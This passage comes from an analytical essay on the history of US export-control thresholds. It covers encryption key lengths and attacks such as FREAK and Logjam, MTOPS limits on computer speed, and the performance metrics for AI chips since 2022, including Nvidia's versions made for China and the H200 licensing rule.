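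In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on their own key-length limits. They removed controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits and on other encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. USIA (2000), the US government's information service, described this as decontrol. The agreement did loosen controls for American companies, but it restricted some others for the first time, because an older rule had exempted all mass-market software whatever its key length, as Digital Data Security, a New Zealand software firm, explains. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, though each member could still decide how to apply it, and at least one, Denmark, had previously had no controls.

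On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer be a major factor in encryption export controls, and the new regulation followed on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export products with keys of any length to private customers everywhere except in seven countries that the US said sponsored terrorism. Most products still had to go through a technical review, but a company could start shipping 30 days after applying if it heard nothing. A company whose product had already passed a review could lengthen the keys by sending a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else.

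The government kept control of the sales it cared about most. Widely sold "retail" products could go to any buyer, but other products needed a licence if the customer was a foreign government. Products designed to protect large communications networks did not count as retail. The rule used the kind of product and the identity of the customer as proxies instead of key length. These fitted the original worry about foreign states and armies better, but they were harder to apply. Diffie and Landau ask, for example, how an exporter should treat a telephone company that a government partly owns.

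### Why the limit collapsed

Faster computers explain why the 40-bit limit could not last, but not why officials gave up on having a limit. The National Research Council assumed that computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months, so a key of fixed length lost one bit of protection in that time. The NSA benefited from faster computers as much as anyone else. By the council's rule, the government could have raised the limit from 40 bits in 1992 to about 45 in 2000 and still read foreign messages at the same cost. Limits on exports of computers themselves were under similar strain in that decade, and officials kept raising them.

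Small increases in the permitted key length were not enough for customers. A 128-bit product cost about as much to build and run as a 40-bit one, so buyers saw no reason to accept less. The argument that the rest of their system was no more secure than a 56-bit key did little to persuade them. Once the public searches had shown that short keys could fail, any limit high enough for customers was far too high for the NSA.

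Foreign competitors made the companies' complaints more credible. A survey cited by EFF found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones by the end of 1997. According to Schneier's *International Cryptography* (1999), officials first claimed that no foreign encryption products existed, and when studies found hundreds, officials said they were no good. Product counts don't show how many people used the products. In 1996 the National Research Council found that foreign customers still widely bought American software despite its weak encryption, because they liked its other features. The council was more worried that customers with high security needs would start to leave. Foreign availability seems to have mattered less for past purchases than for the sales American companies expected to lose.

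Those companies took their case to Congress. Members had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but at first lacked the votes to override a veto. In 1999 one bill passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the House floor when the administration announced its own reform. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in to avoid a law that would have taken away its control over the rules. They add that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

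The timing makes this the most convincing explanation for the end of the key-length limit, although other developments weakened opposition to ending it. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong encryption, which companies would not build if they couldn't export it. European governments had learned about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting satellite and other communications, and lost interest in helping the United States keep encryption weak. The administration had also publicly defended its policy as meeting the needs of the police. Its proposals came to suit police with court orders better than intelligence agencies, so the agencies' support weakened.

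The courts had more influence on a different part of the 2000 rule. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be printed in a book. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. While a grand jury was investigating Philip Zimmermann, the author of the email encryption program PGP, MIT Press published the program as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and the grand jury dropped the case without giving a reason. EFF published its machine's design only on paper because putting it on the internet might have been a crime.

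Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the code of a new encryption method electronically, arguing that the licensing rules violated his constitutional right to free speech. He won in the district court and before an appeals court panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government issued the new regulations and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot. Bernstein's victories therefore left no binding precedent.

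Legal challenges such as Bernstein's probably did affect the regulations. The 2000 rule let people post publicly available source code on the internet without any review, as long as they emailed the government its location or a copy. Lost sales alone would not easily explain this concession, since much of the code was free. But Bernstein's case was about publishing code, and a win might not have ended limits on finished commercial products.

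Besides the lawsuit, the controls faced practical difficulties. By the late 1990s, programmers around the world were jointly writing open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, so if an American program left the country without encryption, foreigners could add it. The National Research Council had found export controls reasonably effective for encryption hardware but much less so for software, which people could send abroad over a telephone line. Diffie and Landau criticize the controls but credit them with holding back encryption for about forty years.

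### The line that stayed on the books

The US control list still covers encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits, or longer than 512 bits for the most common public-key methods. Nearly every modern phone, browser and messaging app exceeds both limits. Exceptions allow almost all of them to be exported, and the government has repeatedly revised those exceptions rather than the thresholds.

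The European Union lifted its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States soon removed the waiting period for sales to EU members and eight other countries, including sales to their governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) opened the mass-market exemption to products above 64 bits. The bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) further adjusted who qualified for the exceptions and what they had to report. The threshold once blocked most sales, but exporters now use it mainly to determine when they need to check which exception applies.

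### FREAK and Logjam

Support for the weak encryption also continued after the policy ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the website's server chooses one. In the 1990s this list included "export" methods with 40-bit keys and 512-bit public keys. American servers supported them too, so that foreign customers with export browsers could connect. After 2000 hardly anybody needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

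In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this. In the first, called FREAK, an attacker on the network between browser and server changed the browser's request to one for export encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key. The browser had asked for something stronger and should have refused the key, but a bug in several popular programs made them accept it. The attacker could then factor the key and read or change the traffic. The first public factoring of a 512-bit key took more than seven months and nearly 300 computers, according to Clayton's survey. By 2015 an attacker could do it in hours on rented machines, and many servers used the same key for long periods, so factoring one key could expose many visitors.

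Two months later, Logjam did much the same to another method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol that all browsers and servers followed, so it didn't need a bug in the browser. Many servers also used the same few standard numbers for their export keys, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break into individual connections quickly.

Both attacks worked on people whose software supported strong encryption, including Americans, who had always been legally free to use it within the United States. Software makers fixed the bug behind FREAK, and browser makers responded to Logjam by refusing connections with such short keys.

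## Computer speed limits in export rules before AI chips

The United States restricted exports of encryption and also of fast computers, which code-breakers need. From 1991 to 2006 it expressed the speed limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), raising the main limit from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS before abandoning the unit.

### What MTOPS measured

CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls, adopted the measure in June 1990. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) explain in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, that the formula mainly combines how many operations of each type the hardware can perform per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The result is a theoretical maximum that does not account for software. Its designers wanted a simple figure that could rank any machine, from a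 desktop to a supercomputer.

MTOPS was a proxy for a computer's usefulness in weapons design, code-breaking and military simulation. A weapons laboratory with a fast computer can simulate designs it would otherwise have to build and test. Simulation also makes the work harder for other countries to detect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, cites an intelligence assessment that fast computers can reduce or eliminate visible activities such as live weapons tests.

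Speed matters most when there is a deadline. Software that detects an incoming missile has to finish within seconds, and a code-breaker may need a key within a day, but a weapons designer can often wait a week for an answer. The MTOPS formula also left out some capabilities that matter for military use, such as how quickly computers can communicate with one another, which command networks depend on heavily.

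### From named machines to country tiers

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were producing millions of small machines and nobody could track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the approval requirement for the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT.

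The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of about ten of the fastest computers, which they listed by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think that the decisions were arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, set at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s. The department based this number on an existing machine, whereas Hafstad had started from what a weapon required. In 1991 the two governments adopted a limit of 195 MTOPS.

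Within two years, office workstations were exceeding the limit. When Bill Clinton visited the computer company Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS but settled on 1,500 after talks with Japan.

In October 1995 Clinton announced a system of four country tiers, which took effect the following January. Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sets out the details:

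- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, could buy computers of any speed without an individual licence.
- Tier 2, which included South Korea, South Africa and Poland, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.
- Tier 4 consisted of countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, and could buy almost nothing.

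Because tier 3 had two limits, the buyer's identity became a second proxy alongside speed. Exporters had to decide for themselves which limit applied, and GAO noted that it can be hard to tell a civilian buyer from a military one in China.

The table gives the main limits for tier 3. The 1991 and 1994 figures predate the tiers and are the speeds at which a computer counted as a supercomputer and could need special safeguards. The table omits an intermediate increase that the president announced in February 2000, according to Johnson (2000).

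| Date | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| by the end of 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

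From 1991 to 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, which is almost ten doublings in ten and a half years, or one about every 13 months. GAO measures from 1993, when the limit was still 195, so it finds nearly the same increase in eight years, which implies a doubling about every ten months.

The increases were uneven. From January 1996 to August 1999, the civilian limit rose so slowly that it would have taken more than four years to double. Over the next 29 months, it doubled about every seven months. If officials had followed the National Research Council's assumption that computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months, the limit would have reached 112,000 MTOPS by January 2002. The actual limit was higher by then, but it had been well below that path for most of the period.

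### A test with two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace the bargaining with a method that anyone could repeat. They start from three premises: some important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern can use the results, and the government can keep the computers from those countries. If any of these is false, a speed limit has no purpose or doesn't work.

They derive a range of workable limits from the premises. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can get despite controls, either because there are too many sellers to police or because these countries can build it themselves. The upper bound is the lowest speed above that point at which an important military use becomes possible. If officials set the limit below this range, they try to block sales they cannot control, and if they set it above the range, they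 allow sales they could have prevented.

To estimate the lower bound, the study considered each machine's size, ease of upgrading, production volume, and number of sales channels. It allowed up to two years for a new product's market to mature. For the upper bound, the researchers asked the people who ran each military application which was the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. That machine can be much slower than the one engineers prefer. For example, according to the study, engineers could have designed the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer.

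In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of research and design applications began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would have passed the test, because buyers in tier 3 could not easily have got around it and it would have covered both groups.

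The study expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. A limit of 6,000, or any other limit meant to protect the uses at 7,000, would then fail. Officials could still protect the military operations with a limit between 7,500 and 10,000. But the study also expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, and the government would then need to find important uses above that speed to justify any limit. Better software would meanwhile reduce the computing power each existing use required, although new and more demanding uses would also appear. The study called for a review at least once a year.

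The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers was at the top of the study's range for 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration explained that it was allowing for growth, since computers of that speed would be widely available within two years. But the limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half the speed that the study described as controllable.

GAO disputed how freely such computers were available. In 1998 it found that tier 3 countries could not buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. Both findings could be right, because GAO looked for foreign suppliers, while the Stanford researchers also counted American machines that anyone could get through dealers and resellers.

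The upper bound was also weak because it was based on what American engineers needed, and a country with different weapons might need different computer speeds. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries of concern might use the computers or what speeds they would need.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998 and concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found plenty of military applications, but it was becoming hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that a controllable computer would greatly speed up.

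### Clusters

The 1995 study had only minimally addressed clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. The export limit applied to each machine separately, so in 1996 a civilian buyer in China needed a licence for one computer of 20,000 MTOPS but could buy ten of 3,000 MTOPS without a licence and connect them. This works like splitting, except that the buyer recombines the parts.

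The rules partly addressed clustering by barring exporters from using the licence exemption for parts they knew would raise a computer's speed above the limit. But a company selling ordinary workstations to a university might not know how the university would connect them. In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from clustering uncontrolled ones.

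Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could substitute for a single powerful computer. Without software from the manufacturer, operators had to do much of the work by hand, and the system was less reliable. An October 2001 Defense Department study concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of the single machines American companies sold. Other Defense officials thought commercial clustering technology had already made the controls useless.

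The State Department took the second view. It argued that clusters could handle the vast majority of applications, except for a few whose calculations are hard to split among computers, and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the necessary software. It also pointed out that the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories were moving from large central computers to clusters. The two laboratories could have bought any computer they liked, so their move is good evidence that weapons designers could work with clusters. It is weaker evidence about a country with fewer skilled programmers, although a less efficient cluster would often only make the designers wait longer.

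### The Power Mac G4

In the summer of 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to come under the controls. Its advertisement showed tanks surrounding the machine. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the narrator said that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and that Pentium PCs were "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats the claim that the government banned exports to 50 countries.

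The actual rule was milder. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) let companies sell computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS to civilian buyers in tier 3 without applying for a licence. But they had to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and the government could then require a licence. Sales to military buyers always needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. None of the accounts of the episode gives the Power Mac's rating, but it was presumably between 2,000 and 6,500 MTOPS, since the problem went away when the notification limit and the military limit both rose to 6,500.

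TechJunkie points out that the administration had decided on that increase before the Power Mac went on sale. It had concluded that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were too widely available to control. But the new limits did not take effect until 23 January 2000, because the law gave Congress about 180 days to review the change. Apple therefore had to treat the Power Mac as sensitive for several months, although it was within that range.

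### Congress and the waiting periods

The waiting period came from a defence law that Congress passed in November 1997. The law required companies to give notice before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries and to report on them after shipment. Revelations that year about American high-performance computers at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and at Chinese sites with possible military links, had made looser limits politically difficult.

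It also required the president to justify every increase in the limit. His report had to cover whether foreign suppliers sold computers with speeds between the old and new limits, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. These are close to the questions in the two-bound test.

At the rate of progress the National Research Council reported, computers become about 26 percent faster for the same price in 180 days. The waiting period alone therefore explains little of the gap between the limits and the speeds of computers on the market. The three and a half years between the 1996 and 1999 revisions mattered much more. But six months is a large part of a desktop computer's commercial life, and each review gave Congress another chance to object.

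The waiting periods also applied to uncontroversial changes. By 2006 the president had to give 60 days' notice before changing the licensing limit and 120 days before moving a country out of tier 3. Bulgaria had to wait until June 2006 to leave tier 3, although it already belonged to NATO and the main export control groups.

In 2001, the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar countries eliminate their MTOPS limit. The United States said it could not agree, partly because Congress had required the use of MTOPS by law.

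### The increase to 190,000

In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the limit from 85,000 MTOPS to 190,000. He predicted in a report to Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to that limit, would be widely available by early that year. GAO checked with the ten companies named in the report. As of May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one.

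The prediction had come from industry. A lobby group of computer companies had written to the Commerce Department in August 2001 to ask for a higher limit, and one of its two chairmen was Unisys's director of government affairs. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources for such studies. In 2001 the department had received only 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It had approved six for sales to China and refused only one of the 16, so manufacturers were evidently losing few sales to the old limit.

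GAO's more serious complaint was that the report barely addressed security, the subject of the law's other two questions. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and their own ability to enforce it, not on the computers' military uses. Yet computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The government had also fallen behind on checking how buyers were using their computers, with more than 700 checks outstanding in China.

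The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly and consulted the other agencies. It conceded that the market might have developed more slowly than expected, but said that effective controls had to account for all the computing power buyers could assemble from ordinary processors. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but thought they didn't matter, because the government could no longer control fast computers effectively.

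GAO was right that the law required an analysis and that nobody had done one properly. On the substance, State's argument is stronger, and the 98 percent figure partly supports it. If nearly all military computing needs less than 190,000 MTOPS, and foreign engineers can reach that speed with clusters, then the lower bound is above the speed needed for almost every use the limit was meant to cover. But this argument supports abolishing the limit, as most Wassenaar countries wanted, and does not explain why 190,000 was better than 85,000.

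The increase also left the US limit above its partners' common limit, which was still 28,000. The partners agreed to 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the American control list followed a year later.

### Weighted teraflops

By 2002 neither government nor industry considered MTOPS a valid measure of computer performance. The formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors perform in bulk for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this could overstate these processors' capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one operation to a whole series of numbers at once. The government considered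 these machines the most important for national security.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. A computer's score, in weighted teraflops, is the number of trillions of these calculations it can perform per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector supercomputer reaches it at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while a cluster of ordinary processors can perform 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3), three times as many, before it needs a licence.

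The bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how ordinary machines compared with vector ones on a range of real applications. Officials had also considered counting processors or measuring how fast data moved between them, but found that such methods were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a measure similar to the one they chose, arguing that it would favour some manufacturers and that other countries would never accept it. The Wassenaar countries accepted the new measure in December 2005.

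The bureau set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops partly because China had already built clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. For some lesser limits that had no international equivalent, officials found a processor whose MTOPS rating matched the old figure, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. One of these limits, part of the controls on countries that supported terrorism, had been 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985. It became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

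## Performance limits for AI chips since 2022

In October 2022, sixteen years after dropping MTOPS, the United States set new performance limits, aimed mainly at China, this time on exports of the individual chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, soon had products just below each new limit, and officials have since changed what they measure several times.

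### Processing speed and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explained that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Earlier controls on help with weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to one. The bureau argued that these controls had become less effective because China deliberately combines its civilian and military industries, so a seller often can't tell how a product will be used. A performance limit avoids that problem because the exporter only has to know the product's performance.

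A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two limits, and officials would normally refuse it. Processing speed was calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, and the limit was 4,800. A chip reaches this limit with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

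The limit on link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips. The chips have to keep sending each other results, so slow links leave them idle for longer.

Both limits closely match Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, giving it a score of 4,992, and has a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Officials seem to have started from a chip whose export they wanted to block, much as the Commerce Department had once started from the Cray-1.

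As with the missile limit, a seller could avoid the control by staying below just one of the two thresholds. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 GB/s and its processing speed unchanged. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, cutting the link from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to make the H800.

The slower link was only a modest handicap. Suppose that each round of training takes ten seconds of calculation and two seconds of exchanging data at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s, the exchange takes three seconds, so the whole round takes 13 seconds instead of 12. Skilled programmers can reduce the loss by having the chips calculate while they exchange data.

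### A limit on density

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a parameter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its products for China around that parameter.

The revised rule kept the measure of processing speed but defined it more clearly, because exporters had complained that it could be calculated in several ways. The measure is now called total processing performance (TPP). The rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) in square millimetres.

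The density limit is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Take a hypothetical chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres. A manufacturer could split the design into four chips, each with a TPP of 4,000, and sell them all below the 4,800 limit to a buyer who reconnects them. Splitting does not change the density, which is 20 for the original and for every piece, so the bureau set a density limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. A manufacturer could still avoid both limits by splitting the design into eleven chips, each with a TPP of about 1,455, but this loophole is less attractive than the first because the buyer would have to connect nearly three times as many chips.

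The bureau could judge each chip by itself, whereas an aggregation rule would have required it to know how many chips a customer already owned.

The rule has graded categories, which for chips made or marketed for data centres work as follows.

| TPP | Density at which the exporter must notify the government | Density at which the exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| under 1,600 | none | none |
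| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 | 5.92 |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 | 5.92 |
| 4,800 or more | not applicable | any |

Chips in the intermediate category technically require a licence, but there is an exception. To use the exception for a sale to China, the exporter notifies the bureau, which has 25 days to consult other agencies and can object. Chips for other purposes, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and can use the notification process above it.

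### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is just below 2,400, where the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. The H20's density is about 2.9, so Nvidia could sell it freely, but if the chip had performed 150 trillion operations a second, Nvidia would have had to notify the government of each new order.

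Nvidia made the H20 from the same large die as the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19. According to CSET, chip designers made their Chinese versions by disabling links and computing cores. Disabled cores still count towards the area, so turning them off lowers density along with TPP. A chip with the H20's TPP and a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use a full-sized die to deliver about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed. The company could still sell chips in China under the density limit, but each unit of processing speed it sold there was more expensive to manufacture.

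The H20 was much better at running finished models than its TPP suggests, because the 2023 rule did not count memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, and needs about 140 billion operations per token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it takes about 17.5 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes of parameters but only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, which means more processing speed would hardly help.

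The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and would need 21 milliseconds for the same job, so the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, is somewhat faster for a single user. The advantage disappears when an operator serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve them all while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these simplified figures, processing speed becomes the bottleneck at around 37 users for the H20 and nearly 300 for the H100. The H20 is also weak for training, where arithmetic matters more.

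In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the Trump administration agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The published limits did not change during this period. Numerical thresholds are supposed to prevent uncertainty, but Nvidia could not tell from one season to the next whether it was allowed to sell a chip it had designed to comply with them.

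### Quotas for whole countries

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried a much broader approach, usually called the diffusion rule. It limited the total computing power a country could import and restricted exports of the most advanced AI models, based on their training compute.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, each had a quota equivalent to 49,901 H100 chips through 2027. The government set the quota in TPP, so more powerful chips used up more of it. One aim was to reduce the worldwide surplus of chips that might end up in China.

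Like Hafstad's weight cap for uranium, this quota limited what a whole country could hold. CSIS thought it would soon become restrictive because chips were improving quickly. The quota allowed about 50,000 H100s, but only 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s, and CSIS estimated it would allow about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027.

The quota shrinks less than it appears to from these numbers. Thirteen thousand GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s, so a country could do as much computing with either. But the country's share of the world's computing power would have shrunk. This was partly the intention, since the rule was meant to keep these countries at least a generation behind the leaders.

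An exemption for small orders could have undermined the quota. A company could import the equivalent of 1,699 H100s without a licence, as long as it notified the government, and these chips did not count towards the national total. Thirty unconnected companies could therefore have imported a total of 50,970, more than the quota. The toxin allowance for each investigator has the same weakness.

Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but American ones had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country with a quota. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7 percent limit. It also warned that countries with quotas would try to depend less on American technology, and that some, such as Poland and the Baltic states, would resent being treated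 as second-class allies.

These predictions were never tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, which is also faster. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the government was to receive 25 percent in exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January.

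Exporters still need a licence for these chips, but officials now review applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau thus added a limit on memory bandwidth, the parameter that made the H20 useful, although the limit is far above the H20's 4,000 GB/s.

These limits also follow existing products. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Both limits are slightly above the specifications of the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000 and does not qualify. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times that of the A100, which the 2022 limits closely fit.

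The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of a model shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for use at home, counting from when the model first went on sale there.
- The sales must not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's performance.
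- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other countries.

The 50 percent condition adjusts automatically, as Hooker recommended, because the limit rises as American customers buy more. However, it has little to do with how dangerous a chip is. Strong American sales make a chip no less useful to a foreign army, yet they would let China buy more of it. The limit is better suited to keeping the United States ahead than to denying China a capability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

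In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms. They think the conditions will be hard to enforce once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them or use shell companies to hide their identity. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claimed, but that is easier than controlling what happens to the chip after it arrives.

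The testing also has a fiscal purpose. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Tang and Tran explain that sending them through an American laboratory lets the government charge a 25 percent tariff. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that the tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a memory bandwidth requirement. Officials thus used TPP, originally a measure of military usefulness, to single out the H200, which is near the middle of that range, for the tariff.

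The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, officials still apply a presumption of denial. This may be because chips shipped to China pass through American customs, but it is odd for a national security rule to be stricter when the chips stay outside China.

### Processors that officials did not mean to control

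The chip limits apply to almost any chip fast enough to reach them. CSET analysed more than 900 chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need notification before export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three Tachyum processors appeared to need a full licence.

The Xeons are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's ordinary software. CSET thinks the bureau probably did not intend to control them, because its list of covered chip types omits CPUs, while a separate and much milder control written at the same time names them. Manufacturers have since been adding circuits for AI calculations to CPUs, partly because moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip takes time. CSET expects more CPUs to cross the limits as this continues.

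It is also harder to work out how a CPU compares with the limits. Manufacturers rarely publish the operations per second that the rule requires, so exporters have to multiply the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. But a CPU has a base speed and a higher speed it can reach temporarily, and the bureau had not specified which to use.

The rule lets the exporter choose which clock speed to use when calculating a chip's performance, and that choice can determine whether the exporter has to notify the government. A hypothetical CPU has 60 cores, each performing 2,000 operations on 8-bit numbers per cycle, and an area of 1,000 square millimetres. At a base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 1,920 and its density 1.92, and the exporter can sell it freely. At 3 billion cycles per second, its TPP is 2,880 and its density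 2.88, and the exporter has to notify the government.

CSET did not recommend simply exempting CPUs, because Chinese companies could then use more of them to run models and save their scarce AI chips for developing new ones. But keeping the controls might push Chinese customers towards domestic processors, and 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023 came from China. In the short run, CSET expected manufacturers to sell CPUs with the AI circuits disabled, as they had done with AI chips.

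### Smuggling and rented chips

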